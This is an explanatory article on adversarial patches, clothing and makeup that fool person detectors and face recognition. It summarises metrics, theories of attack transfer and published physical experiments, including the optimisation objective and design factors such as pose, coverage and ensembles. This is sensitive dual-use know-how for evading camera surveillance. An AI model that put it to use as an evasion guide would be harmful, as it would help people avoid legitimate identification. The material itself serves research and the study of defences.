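# Adversarial clothing, makeup and protest tactics against person detection and facial recognition

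## How cameras find and identify people, and what fooling them means

People wear adversarial clothing, makeup and accessories to make a camera's software make mistakes when it detects or identifies people. A *person detector* is a model that draws a box around each person in an image and gives the box a confidence score, usually from 0 to 1. *Face recognition* turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with stored embeddings to identify the person. Some tricks use an *adversarial pattern*, an image computed to mislead a model. The pattern can be printed on a patch that covers part of the body, or on adversarial clothing that covers most of it. Other tricks, such as wearing a scarf or mask, carrying an umbrella or pointing a light at the lens, need no computing. All of these are *physical attacks* because they change the scene in front of the camera rather than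 the image file.

Reuters described police cameras scanning tourists, shoppers and office workers as they walked by in *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The Metropolitan Police credit facial recognition with helping to arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024. The force used to run it from vans, but Computer Weekly reported a plan to fix cameras to lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

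### One passer-by, from lens to alert

A surveillance system may use as many as nine steps to find and identify a person: camera, person detector, tracker, face detector, alignment, embedding, comparison with a watchlist, alert and human check. Few systems need all nine. A shop that only counts its customers doesn't need to detect faces, and police looking for wanted people from a camera van can go straight to face detection.

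A failure at the camera is the worst kind for the operator because no later step can restore detail that the lens didn't capture. Even a person's position in the picture can cause one. *Terminology* (2022), the College of Policing's official glossary for police in England and Wales, defines a "zone of recognition" as the space in which the camera captures faces well enough to recognise them. This zone is generally smaller than the camera's whole view, so the software can fail to recognise someone near the edge of the picture even when a human can see them plainly.

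The person detector goes through the frames and proposes boxes. The *detection threshold* is the confidence score below which the system discards a box. If the woman's shirt pushes her score under it, a people counter misses her and an intruder alarm does not go off. The camera usually keeps recording, and a guard who looks at the screen can still see her. But Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that in some systems the detector triggers the recording, so a missed detection can also leave the operator without footage.

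A detector can also put the box in the wrong place. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) separates failures with no box from failures in which the box landed on the patch or somewhere else. Two detectors from the widely used YOLO family drew no box in 93 to 95% of their failures. Two vision-language models, which write box coordinates as text in response to a prompt, always gave a box in the main test. When they failed, the box was wrong, which is harder for the rest of the system to notice than a missing box.

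The tracker links the woman's boxes across frames into one path with one identity number. In the usual method, which O'Shea-Wheller (2026) describes in *ByteTraX*, a motion model predicts where each person will be in the next frame, the tracker measures how much each new box overlaps that prediction, and a matching algorithm pairs boxes with paths. *ByteTrack* (2021), a very common tracker, also keeps low-scoring boxes and tries to match them to any paths the high-scoring boxes left unmatched, so brief drops in the score have little effect. If the score stays too low for too long, the path breaks and the woman gets a new number when she reappears, or two people who cross may swap numbers. Face recognition on single frames still works when this happens.

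*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) divides face recognition into four steps. Face detection draws a box around each face, and poor light or a partly covered face can defeat it. If it fails, the software has no face to recognise, though a person detector can still find a masked person's body. Alignment locates the eyes, nose and mouth and produces a frontal view; if it misplaces them, the next step starts from a distorted face. Feature extraction then produces the embedding. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) lists FaceNet and ArcFace among the representative networks for this step, which are trained to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. Matching compares the new embedding *a* with each stored embedding *b*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|),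 which is high for two pictures of the same person and low for pictures of different people.

In live police use, the stored faces form a *watchlist* of people officers are looking for. The system raises an alert when a face's similarity to a stored one passes a threshold, which is separate from the person detector's. Raising this threshold reduces false alerts for strangers but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed. In an example from the College of Policing, ten people on the watchlist pass the camera and the system correctly raises an alert for nine, so the true recognition rate is 90%, with one missed alert. A disguise that works counts as a missed alert in these figures.

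The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains that, in the last step, an officer compares the two images and decides whether they match. It adds that the system blurs the faces of people not on the list and deletes their biometric data. A pattern computed to mislead a network has no special effect on the officer's judgment, but the officer looks only after an alert, so a person who prevents the alert also avoids this check. That person may still be identified later. According to a document that the UK Parliament published, all police forces also run face recognition after the event, against a national database that includes pictures of people taken on arrest.

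### Three different aims

A person might want to avoid being detected, avoid being identified, or stop an operator from linking sightings of them on different cameras. People often confuse these goals, but evidence about whether a tactic achieves one is of little use in judging whether it achieves the others.

A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector can leave face recognition unaffected, because the two are separately trained models. The face model processes a crop around the head, which includes little of the shirt, and a face detector can search the whole frame without a person detector. The patches that Liang and colleagues tested were on the middle of the body and left the head fully visible.

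The exception is a system that looks for faces only after it detects a person. Frigate, a camera system that runs on the owner's own computer, works this way, according to its *Face Recognition* manual page. In such a system, the shirt could also prevent identification, but only while the detector keeps missing the wearer. Frigate runs recognition on many frames while a person is in view, gives larger faces more weight, and chooses a name based on all the attempts, so a few clear frames may be enough to identify someone who was hidden in many others.

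Sightings of a person can be linked without a name or a face. Wei and colleagues note that recognition in surveillance video can also draw on body shape and gait. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, a help page for its home cameras, mentions body size and clothing colour as extra signals for when a face is not visible. If nobody else on the street is wearing a loud adversarial shirt, the shirt makes it much easier for software or a detective to link sightings of its wearer.

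Attacks on face recognition also differ in their goal. *Dodging* succeeds when the software fails to match a person to their own record, and *impersonation* succeeds when it matches them to a specific other person. Usage varies. Petrelli and colleagues reserve "dodging" for attempts to be matched to any other person, and use "evasion" for attempts to match nobody.

The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. In a *white-box* attack, attackers have the model's inner workings and can calculate which colour changes lower its score. In a *black-box* attack they don't, so they may compute the pattern on a *surrogate model* that they can use and hope for *transfer*, which means that the pattern also works against a model it wasn't computed on. Separately trained models can share weaknesses, which explains why transfer happens but not how often. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades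 Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) covers both cases, with white-box attacks on one set of detectors and then a trial of the same method on unseen ones. Someone who faces a police camera in the street is normally limited to a black-box attack.

### Ten frames and a threshold

The commonest measure in this literature is the *attack success rate*, the share of test images or trials in which the attack works. A small example with invented scores shows how much rests on the definition. A camera films the woman twice on the same walk, once in a plain shirt and once in the patterned one, and the detector gives her these scores in ten frames:

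| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shirt | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Patterned shirt | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector draws a box around her only in frames 1, 5 and 9 when she wears the patterned shirt. It misses her in the other seven of the ten frames, so the attack success rate is 70%. It also misses her in frame 8 when she wears the plain shirt, perhaps because a lamppost is in the way. If that frame is excluded, the pattern hides her from the detector in six of nine frames, or 67%.

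If only the threshold changes, the same shirt succeeds in no frames out of ten at 0.1, three at 0.3 and nine at 0.7. The choice of threshold could therefore give an author an impressive 90% success rate or reassure an operator with a rate of zero.

Raising the detection threshold also makes patches more successful against real detectors. Liang and colleagues pasted patches digitally onto photographs of people, with white-box access, and varied the threshold. Against YOLO26s, a current detector, success rose from 40.7% at a threshold of 0.1 to 65.3% at 0.5. Against GDINO-Tiny, which finds objects from a text description, it rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. Operators cannot simply set the threshold near zero, though, because low-scoring boxes are more often false and can trigger false alarms.

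Published studies use different thresholds. The visible-thermal clothing study used 0.6, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) used 0.7. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) averaged results over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives 59% for the invented shirt. Averaging is fairer than choosing one convenient threshold, but a camera runs at only one setting at a time.

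A pattern's measured success also depends on the garment it is compared with. In the digital tests of the thermal study, figures in ordinary clothing escaped detection 4.65% of the time, figures with a random pattern 38.19%, and figures with the optimised pattern 86.38%. A random pattern was therefore enough to produce nearly half of the optimised pattern's escape rate. Liang and colleagues controlled for this by counting only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found a person in normal clothes.

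A box must also be in roughly the right place to count as a detection. The usual test is *intersection over union*, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with 0.5 as a common minimum. This test can overstate an attack's success. If the detector draws a huge box around a person and half the street, the overlap falls below 0.5 and the attack counts as a success, even though the detection would still have set off an alarm. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) reports that the success rate of an earlier adversarial texture dropped significantly when less overlap was required.

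The other main measure is *average precision*, a score from 0 to 100% for how well a detector finds its targets. At any threshold, precision is the share of boxes that really contain a person, and recall is the share of people who get a box. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and average precision is the area under that curve. A strong attack lowers it. Unlike the attack success rate, average precision depends on how the scores rank, not how high they are, so the two measures can differ widely. Suppose the detector in the example drew no false boxes. All ten of the woman's boxes would then be correct, however low their scores, and average precision would be 100% in the same ten frames that gave an attack success rate of 70%.

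Both measures treat frames separately, but the frames of a walk past a camera form a continuous sequence. If the tracker keeps boxes with confidence as low as 0.3, it has boxes for her in seven of the ten frames, and a motion model could bridge the gaps of one and two frames. An operator who needs only one good look at her has it in frame 9. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores whole videos. It reports the average share of missed frames and the detector's mean confidence in the frames where it detected the wearer most strongly. The second measure is closer to what matters to someone trying to cross a square unseen.

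### Many cameras, one model

The example so far has had one woman and one camera, but operators buy software for whole networks. British Transport Police run their live face recognition on a single algorithm, NEC's NeoFace M40. *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), in the newsletter Crow's Nest, linked to a report that Hong Kong's police are adding face recognition to their street cameras, with a target of 60,000 cameras by 2028. Many cameras or machines running the same model form a *homogeneous fleet*, and an error in one is likely to occur in all of them. Can one trick fool every unit in such a fleet, or do differences in angle, distance and light between cameras prevent that?

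How quickly defenders respond also matters, because a trick that works everywhere might last a week or several years. Some responses are easy, such as changing a threshold, which is a setting. Replacing a face recognition algorithm takes more work because, as the College of Policing notes, embeddings are proprietary to each algorithm and the police would have to generate new ones from the original images.

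## Why a pattern made for one model can fool another

A pattern computed on a surrogate model has to work on the camera's model, at angles and in light that the wearer can't control. Designers can account for angles and light in the calculation. Transfer to another model is harder to plan for, and researchers disagree about why it happens.

### Computing a pattern

A neural network turns pixels into a score through a long series of simple calculations, so a program can work backwards and find how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. The list of these effects is called the *gradient*. Developers train a model by using gradients to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, but an attacker uses gradients to adjust the image instead.

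Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a pattern for a square of cardboard held in front of the body. Their program ran the detector YOLOv2 over photographs of pedestrians and pasted a pattern, at first random colours, onto each person it found. It then measured the detection scores with the pattern in place, changed the pattern slightly to lower them, and repeated the process.

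A pattern tuned to one exact picture often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the usual remedy, *expectation over transformation*, which optimises the average result over many random changes to the view. Combined with the penalties that Thys and colleagues used, the objective is to choose the pattern *p* that minimises

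E[ *s*(*x* ⊕ *t*(*p*)) ] + α·*N*(*p*) + β·*V*(*p*)

Here *x* is a photograph of a person and *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or brightness, or a fold. The symbol ⊕ means pasting the transformed pattern onto the photograph, and *s* is the detector's highest score for a person in the result. E is the average over all the photographs and transformations. *N* penalises colours that do not print by adding up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. *V* penalises fine noise by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The numbers α and β weight the two penalties.

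The averaging works well on solid objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a standard image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, and a turtle in two. They used no colour penalty and instead treated colour error as another random transformation, because their printer's colours varied from one print to the next. However, the wider the range of views a pattern must work from, the more it generally has to change the object's appearance.

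Cloth adds folds to that range. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, simulated these folds by bending the pattern along random creases while optimising it.

The choice of which score to minimise, *s*, also affects transfer. YOLOv2 gives each box one score for containing any object and another for each type of object. When Thys and colleagues minimised the score for "person", the pattern tended to make the detector see some other type of object. One version, computed against both scores together, came to look like a teddy bear and was labelled as one. They point out that such a patch transfers less well to a model whose training data had no teddy bears. Minimising the general object score alone avoided this problem and hid people better.

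Newer objectives attack more of the detector at once. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then deletes the duplicates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds one term for how well the boxes fit the person and another for how the top-scoring boxes overlap, because lowering the scores alone may still let the detector recover a good box. Its confidence term uses the average score of the boxes, which suits a wearer less well than the highest score would, because one surviving box is enough to set off an alarm.

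### Many small pushes in the same direction

The oldest and simplest of the main explanations comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker may change each of *n* inputs by at most ε, the most effective attack raises or lowers every input by ε, depending on the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With a change of 0.01, an average weight of 0.01 and 300,000 inputs, the shift is 30, although no single input changes enough for anyone to notice.

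On this view, the direction of a change matters much more than its exact values, so the changes that fool a model fill broad regions of possible inputs. Models trained for the same task should learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one should usually fool the others.

Suppose two toy detectors score the same three inputs, detector A with weights (3, −1, 2) and detector B with weights (2, 1, 3). An attacker who knows only A and can move each input by 0.5 will choose the change (−0.5, +0.5, −0.5), which lowers A's score by 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3. The same change also lowers B's score, by 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Only the change to the second input raises B's score, because the two detectors' weights for that input have opposite signs.

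Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by computing adversarial images of handwritten digits on a deep network and showing them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a model designed to be much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. The linear explanation therefore accounts for much of the transfer but, as they acknowledged, not all of it.

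Later measurements weakened the strict form of the linear theory. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the theory assumes that a picture and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. Small changes to the picture could still add up across several pieces, but a single set of weights can't describe the network's response along the whole path.

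### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea of a shared direction into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let *g* be the gradient of the target model's error and *ĝ* that of the surrogate's. The attacker takes a step of length ε along *ĝ*. For small steps, the target's error rises by about

ε · (*ĝ·g*) / |*ĝ*|

With full access to the target, the attacker would step along *g* itself and gain ε|*g*|. Dividing one by the other leaves *ĝ·g* / (|*ĝ*||*g*|), the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For detectors A and B it is 11/14, or about 0.79, so a step computed on A does 79% of the damage to B that a step computed on B would do. (The toy example gave two thirds, because it limited the change to each input rather than the overall length.)

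When two cameras in a fleet run the same model, their gradients for the same image are identical, so the cosine in the formula is 1. A pattern that fools one camera only has to keep working from the other's view, because it doesn't need to transfer between models.

A larger *g* also makes a target easier to fool with any surrogate, because the target's score reacts more strongly to small changes. In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when the gradients were more closely aligned. Simpler surrogates generally worked better than complex ones, because their gradients depended less on which examples they were trained on. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. An attacker may therefore need little knowledge of the target, but can't measure the cosine without access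 to it.

Larger image models fit this account less well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular to each other (their cosines were close to 0), yet most adversarial images computed on one network also fooled the others. The researchers also plotted where each network stopped giving the right answer for an example image, and these boundaries lined up well.

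The two results can both be right. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the starting picture, and the formula of Demontis and colleagues holds only for small changes or nearly linear functions. Liu and colleagues had to allow larger changes before their images transferred well. A printed pattern that replaces most of a shirt's appearance is a very large change, so the cosine between two models' gradients is probably a poor guide to whether the pattern will transfer.

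### Useful details that people ignore

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the cause to the training data. A model learns whatever helps it predict the label, including faint regularities that people don't notice. These *non-robust features* are useful on ordinary images, but a small deliberate change can reverse them.

Researchers tested whether the alterations that fool a model contain real information about the class it wrongly predicts. They slightly altered each image in a training set so that a model mistook it for another class, such as a dog for a cat, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, almost the whole set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, in a dataset with ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The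 alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes used as labels.

This predicts that patterns will transfer between models that learned the same faint regularities, even if their designs differ. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a similar set made with one model, ResNet-50. The networks that learned most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. Five is a small sample, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a supporting result from another researcher, who found that a new network learned nothing useful from adversarial changes built specifically not to transfer. Those changes still fooled the model they were made for, so non-robust features can't be the only weakness.

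*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so they may be less strange than they look.

### Shared data, shared design

If models inherit weaknesses from their data, it matters whether the surrogate and the target share training images or only a design. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these factors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of faked faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of initial training and five sets of fakes, and then compared pairs that differed in only one respect.

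Every kind of similarity between models helped, but the most important kind depended on the attack. For a standard attack, an identical model design added 22 percentage points to the success rate. For an attack that used expectation over transformation, as clothing designers do, the same initial training added 21 points and the same set of fakes added 19, both more than a shared design did. If the finding carries over from digital changes to printed ones, an operator who buys a model with a new design, trained on the same public images, may gain less protection than expected.

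Most current vision models are either convolutional networks, which process an image starting from small groups of neighbouring pixels, or transformers, which divide it into tiles and relate every tile to every other. Attacks often transfer well between models of the same family. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, reports success rates of 91 to 93% between transformers and 72 to 82% between convolutional networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between small and large versions of the same design. It also found that adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks, makes it a better surrogate because the model then relies on broader, more meaningful parts of the image that other models also use.

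Results are weaker between model families. In *NAT* (2025), changes computed on an older convolutional network fooled seven transformers 25% of the time on average with a single query, and 53.5% of the time with 40 queries, which a person walking past a camera doesn't get. Cools and colleagues report success rates from 40% to almost 100% against four transformers that decide whether a picture contains a person. They describe this as transfer from convolutional networks, but they seem to have optimised a separate patch for each transformer, so mainly the method carried over. The patches were also digital and very large compared with the picture.

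In theory, a pattern that fools a conventional detector might not fool a vision-language model. Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures, not from boxes around people, so they might pick up different regularities than a conventional detector does. But developers build many products on the same few image encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers. Cools and colleagues cite AdvCLIP, an attack on the widely used encoder CLIP in which one patch disrupted every task built on it. Products from different companies could therefore share a weakness without their buyers knowing.

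### Computing on several models at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target model can design one pattern to fool several surrogate models, together called an *ensemble*. The attacker hopes that a pattern that fools all of them exploits a weakness most models share.

In the toy example, the weights of A and B add up to (5, 0, 5). The best change for the sum is (−0.5, 0, −0.5), which leaves the second input unchanged because the two detectors' weights for it cancel out. The table adds an unseen detector C with weights (1, 3, 2).

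| Change computed on | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| A and B together | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

If each score had to fall by 2.2 to drop below its threshold, the change computed on A alone would hide the wearer only from A, while the joint change would hide them from both A and B. Neither would hide them from C, though the joint change comes closer. The joint change is not always better. If C's second weight were −3 instead of 3, the change computed on A would lower C's score by 3 and the joint change would lower it by only 1.5. Using an ensemble makes the change rely less on details that the models disagree about, which helps on average but not every time.

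Liu and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred much better when computed on several networks at once. When they used one network, the other networks still classified 5 to 39% of the images correctly. When they used four, the fifth classified at most 6% correctly, even though the images had been changed less. The difference was greater when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. Images computed on one network produced the chosen label on another at most 4% of the time, compared with 11 to 46% for images computed on an ensemble. In face recognition, impersonation should therefore transfer less easily than dodging.

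### No guarantee for an unseen camera

None of these explanations lets anyone calculate in advance whether a pattern will fool an unknown model. Certified defences come with proofs, but those guarantees help the system's operator rather than the wearer. Transfer can also fail almost completely. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested physical attacks on eight models and found a transfer rate of 0.6% for one pair. Thys and colleagues wrote that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

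Averages can also hide how much an attack's success depends on the choice of surrogate. In the deepfake study, the mean success rate across surrogates was 7% for the standard attack and 20% for the other. When Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any attack from any sufficiently different surrogate worked, the rate was 64%. The 64% figure is relevant to a defender, who has to worry about the best attack, but it is of little use to someone with one shirt, who can't try a different pattern for every frame.

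The theory explains even less about printing, distance and cloth. Most of it concerns changes to an image file, where the attacker controls every pixel. Expectation over transformation covers only the views its designer thought to include, and Athalye and colleagues state that it gives "no guarantees" outside them. If a person is 60 pixels tall in the frame, a print on the chest may cover only about 20 by 20 pixels, and the camera blends detail finer than a pixel into flat colour before the detector receives the image. The penalty on fine noise favours patterns that lose less this way, but it can't show how far away a particular shirt stops working.

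## Experiments with patches and clothing against person detectors

To be useful to a wearer, a pattern must still fool the detector after it has been printed, worn on a moving body and captured by a camera. Researchers test this by printing the pattern, filming someone who holds or wears it, and running a detector on the footage. Most papers also include digital tests, in which a program pastes the pattern onto photographs of people or drapes it over simulated ones. Most of the published results come from digital tests because they are easier to run, but a pattern's digital and physical results can differ widely.

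### From a square of cardboard to a full outfit

Thys and colleagues computed a patch against the YOLOv2 detector and printed it on a cardboard square, and later papers try to outperform it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the printed patch hid people from the detector. But in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) class the physical test as qualitative, since it was a demonstration with no success rate.

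Even the digital results vary between research groups. Bagley's group and Yan's group each rebuilt the patch for YOLOv2 and pasted it onto people in INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs. Both groups defined the detector's average precision on the untouched photographs as 100%. With the patch, average precision fell to 25% in Bagley's test and 5.7% in Yan's.

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* moved the pattern onto cloth. The researchers computed patterns against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, simulating how a shirt front bends, and filmed people moving around in the printed shirts. For comparison, they printed a patch of the Thys type on the same style of white T-shirt. Outdoors, the new shirt hid its wearer in 47% of frames, compared with 17% for the older patch. A version that treated the cloth as a flat sheet reached 36%, so simulating the bends added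 about 11 percentage points. With a new wearer in a new place, the shirt worked in 59% of frames against YOLOv2 and 48% against Faster R-CNN.

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues focused on how well patterns transfer to other detectors, photograph collections and types of object. They computed the patterns against several common detectors, singly and in ensembles, then tested them on posters and clothes in front of real cameras. In their demonstration, a pattern computed on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, evaded YOLOv2.

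*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) added the curve of the body and partial blocking of the pattern to the simulation. Its clothes hid the wearer from YOLOv2 up to 100% of the time when the wearer stood still and 77% of the time when they moved.

A chest patch moves out of the camera's view when the wearer turns. Hu and colleagues therefore designed a texture that can cover a garment of any cut, so that some of it always faces the camera, and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* also covered whole T-shirts and trousers, but made the pattern look like ordinary camouflage. A program shifts points on the cloth, each of which controls the shape of the coloured blotch around it.

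Three later groups rebuilt both patterns and tested them on simulated people. Zhou and colleagues used walking figures filmed by raised cameras. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) placed a figure in street scenes with different weather and light, and *UV-ATTACK* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) used figures in many poses. Each group computed the patterns on the same detector it then attacked.

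| Pattern | Zhou and colleagues, YOLOv3 | Wang and colleagues, YOLOv5 | Li and colleagues, Fast R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating texture (2022) | 80.7% | 39.1% | 6.8% |
| Camouflage (2023) | 40.8% | 73.6% | 25.5% |

The two patterns rank in the opposite order in the first column from the other two. Pose explains part of the spread. When Li and colleagues kept the figures in a fixed pose, the camouflage pattern succeeded 97.2% of the time against the same detector, so a pattern tuned to one pose can lose about three quarters of its effect when the wearer bends or reaches. How much of the outfit the pattern covers explains another part. Wang and colleagues found that the repeating texture's score rose from 39.1% to 96.9% when they tiled it over the whole outfit, and the Thys patch's from 12.6% to 62.1%. Untiled, the Thys patch did no better than an unoptimised random camouflage, which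 scored 12.8%.

In all three papers, the group's new pattern performed best. But each group had built the test scenes with the same simulator it used to compute its pattern, which put the older patterns at a disadvantage. The re-tests are therefore weak evidence about which pattern is best, though they are good evidence that success depends on pose, coverage and camera position.

### Clothes for people who walk

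Li and colleagues used short videos of five people to train a three-dimensional model of each person that can be reposed and repainted in under half a second. When designing the pattern, they averaged over random poses as well as the usual range of views, then printed it on long-sleeved tops and trousers. In simulation, a pattern on the upper body alone hid the figure from an R-CNN detector 23% of the time. Covering the arms too raised this to 47%, and adding the thighs raised it to 84%.

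The clothes worked in 82% of frames in physical tests against Fast R-CNN, the detector used to compute the pattern. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 85% for the physical tests, and 92 to 98% for six videos shot in a classroom, a home, an office and outdoors at three times of day. It does not explain why these figures differ. For comparison, it reports 25% for the 2023 camouflage pattern when wearers moved freely.

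Zhou and colleagues optimised their pattern over whole walks, giving extra weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident. They printed it on a shirt, trousers and a hat. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground, the walker started 3 metres away, and each clip lasted about three seconds. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames on average, but it missed the wearer in every frame in only 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%).

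The clothing was much less effective without the hat, when the detector missed the wearer in 61.7% of frames and throughout only six clips. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the head is one of the detector's main cues for a person. When they left out the simulation of moving cloth, the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer fell to 56.6%, and it missed the wearer throughout only one clip.

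The test included no clips of ordinary clothes for comparison, only of four versions of the adversarial outfit. Camera position alone made a big difference in the simulations, where the weakest rival pattern hid the figure in 7.3% of frames at one end of the range of camera angles and 52.5% at the other. The physical clips were filmed from near the end where patterns succeeded more easily, so some of the 86.2% may be people whom YOLOv3 would have missed anyway. The gap of about 30 points between the full design and the version without moving cloth is safer evidence that the pattern itself worked.

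Wang and colleagues built their camouflage from 76 small tiles, using a program to choose the shapes inside each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. In the physical test, they filmed people turning through a full circle in the new camouflage, the 2023 camouflage or an ordinary one. The new pattern evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most angles, the 2023 pattern's success rate varied sharply with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

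All these garments are conspicuous, though some could pass for a loud print. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on heating pads under the fabric. A dye on the surface then turns clear and reveals the pattern within 50 seconds, while the warm shapes of the pads disrupt detection by infrared cameras. Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. The dye turns clear at around 30 °C, so on a hot day the pattern would presumably appear without the heater.

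### Trying a pattern on a different detector

Most of the rates so far come from detectors on which the designers had computed the pattern, so they leave transfer untested.

Yan and colleagues made patches using each of eight detectors, then tested every patch on all eight by pasting it onto people in photographs. The results table labels its rows as the detectors being attacked, but the text says the columns are. The text is probably right, because if the table's labels were correct, a patch made using YOLOv2 would cut Faster R-CNN's average precision to about 1%, while a patch made using Faster R-CNN itself would leave it at 28%. The paper's comparison with five older methods also supports the text, since YOLOv2 was generally the easiest detector to fool there and Faster R-CNN generally the hardest.

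If the table's columns are the detectors under attack, a patch made on YOLOv2 left Faster R-CNN at 44% on the INRIA photographs, against 28% for a patch made on Faster R-CNN itself. Patches lost less of their effect when transferred within the YOLO family. The YOLOv2 patch left YOLOv8 at 12%, against 7% for YOLOv8's own patch, and did slightly better on YOLOv5 than YOLOv5's own patch. All eight patches brought YOLOv2 down to about 1% or less. On these photographs, the detector under attack mattered more than the detector used to make the patch. The paper's text calls for caution because it contains another slip, describing the attacks as generally stronger on INRIA than on COCO when all eight patches did more damage to their own detector on COCO.

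Bagley and colleagues' patches transferred much less well. They grouped the pixels of each patch into small blocks of flat colour, which should remain visible from farther away than fine detail, and computed the patches using YOLOv2. The table shows average precision for one of their two patches and for a patch of random pixels, both pasted onto photographs. DETR is a transformer-based detector.

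| Detector under attack | Computed patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 22% | 92% |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 27% | 92% |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 78% | 88% |
| Faster R-CNN | 69% | 95% |
| DETR | 49% | 78% |

The smallest YOLOv5 was nearly as vulnerable as YOLOv2, but the computed patch lowered the largest version's score by only ten points more than random pixels did. An operator might therefore gain some protection just by running a bigger version of the same detector, though this would take more computing power.

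Bagley and colleagues then tried the patches physically on detectors other than YOLOv2, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". They attribute this to the patches losing effectiveness between the image file and the camera, in addition to the loss from transferring them to a different detector. Other groups may have had similar failures and left them out, in which case the published transfer rates are too high on average.

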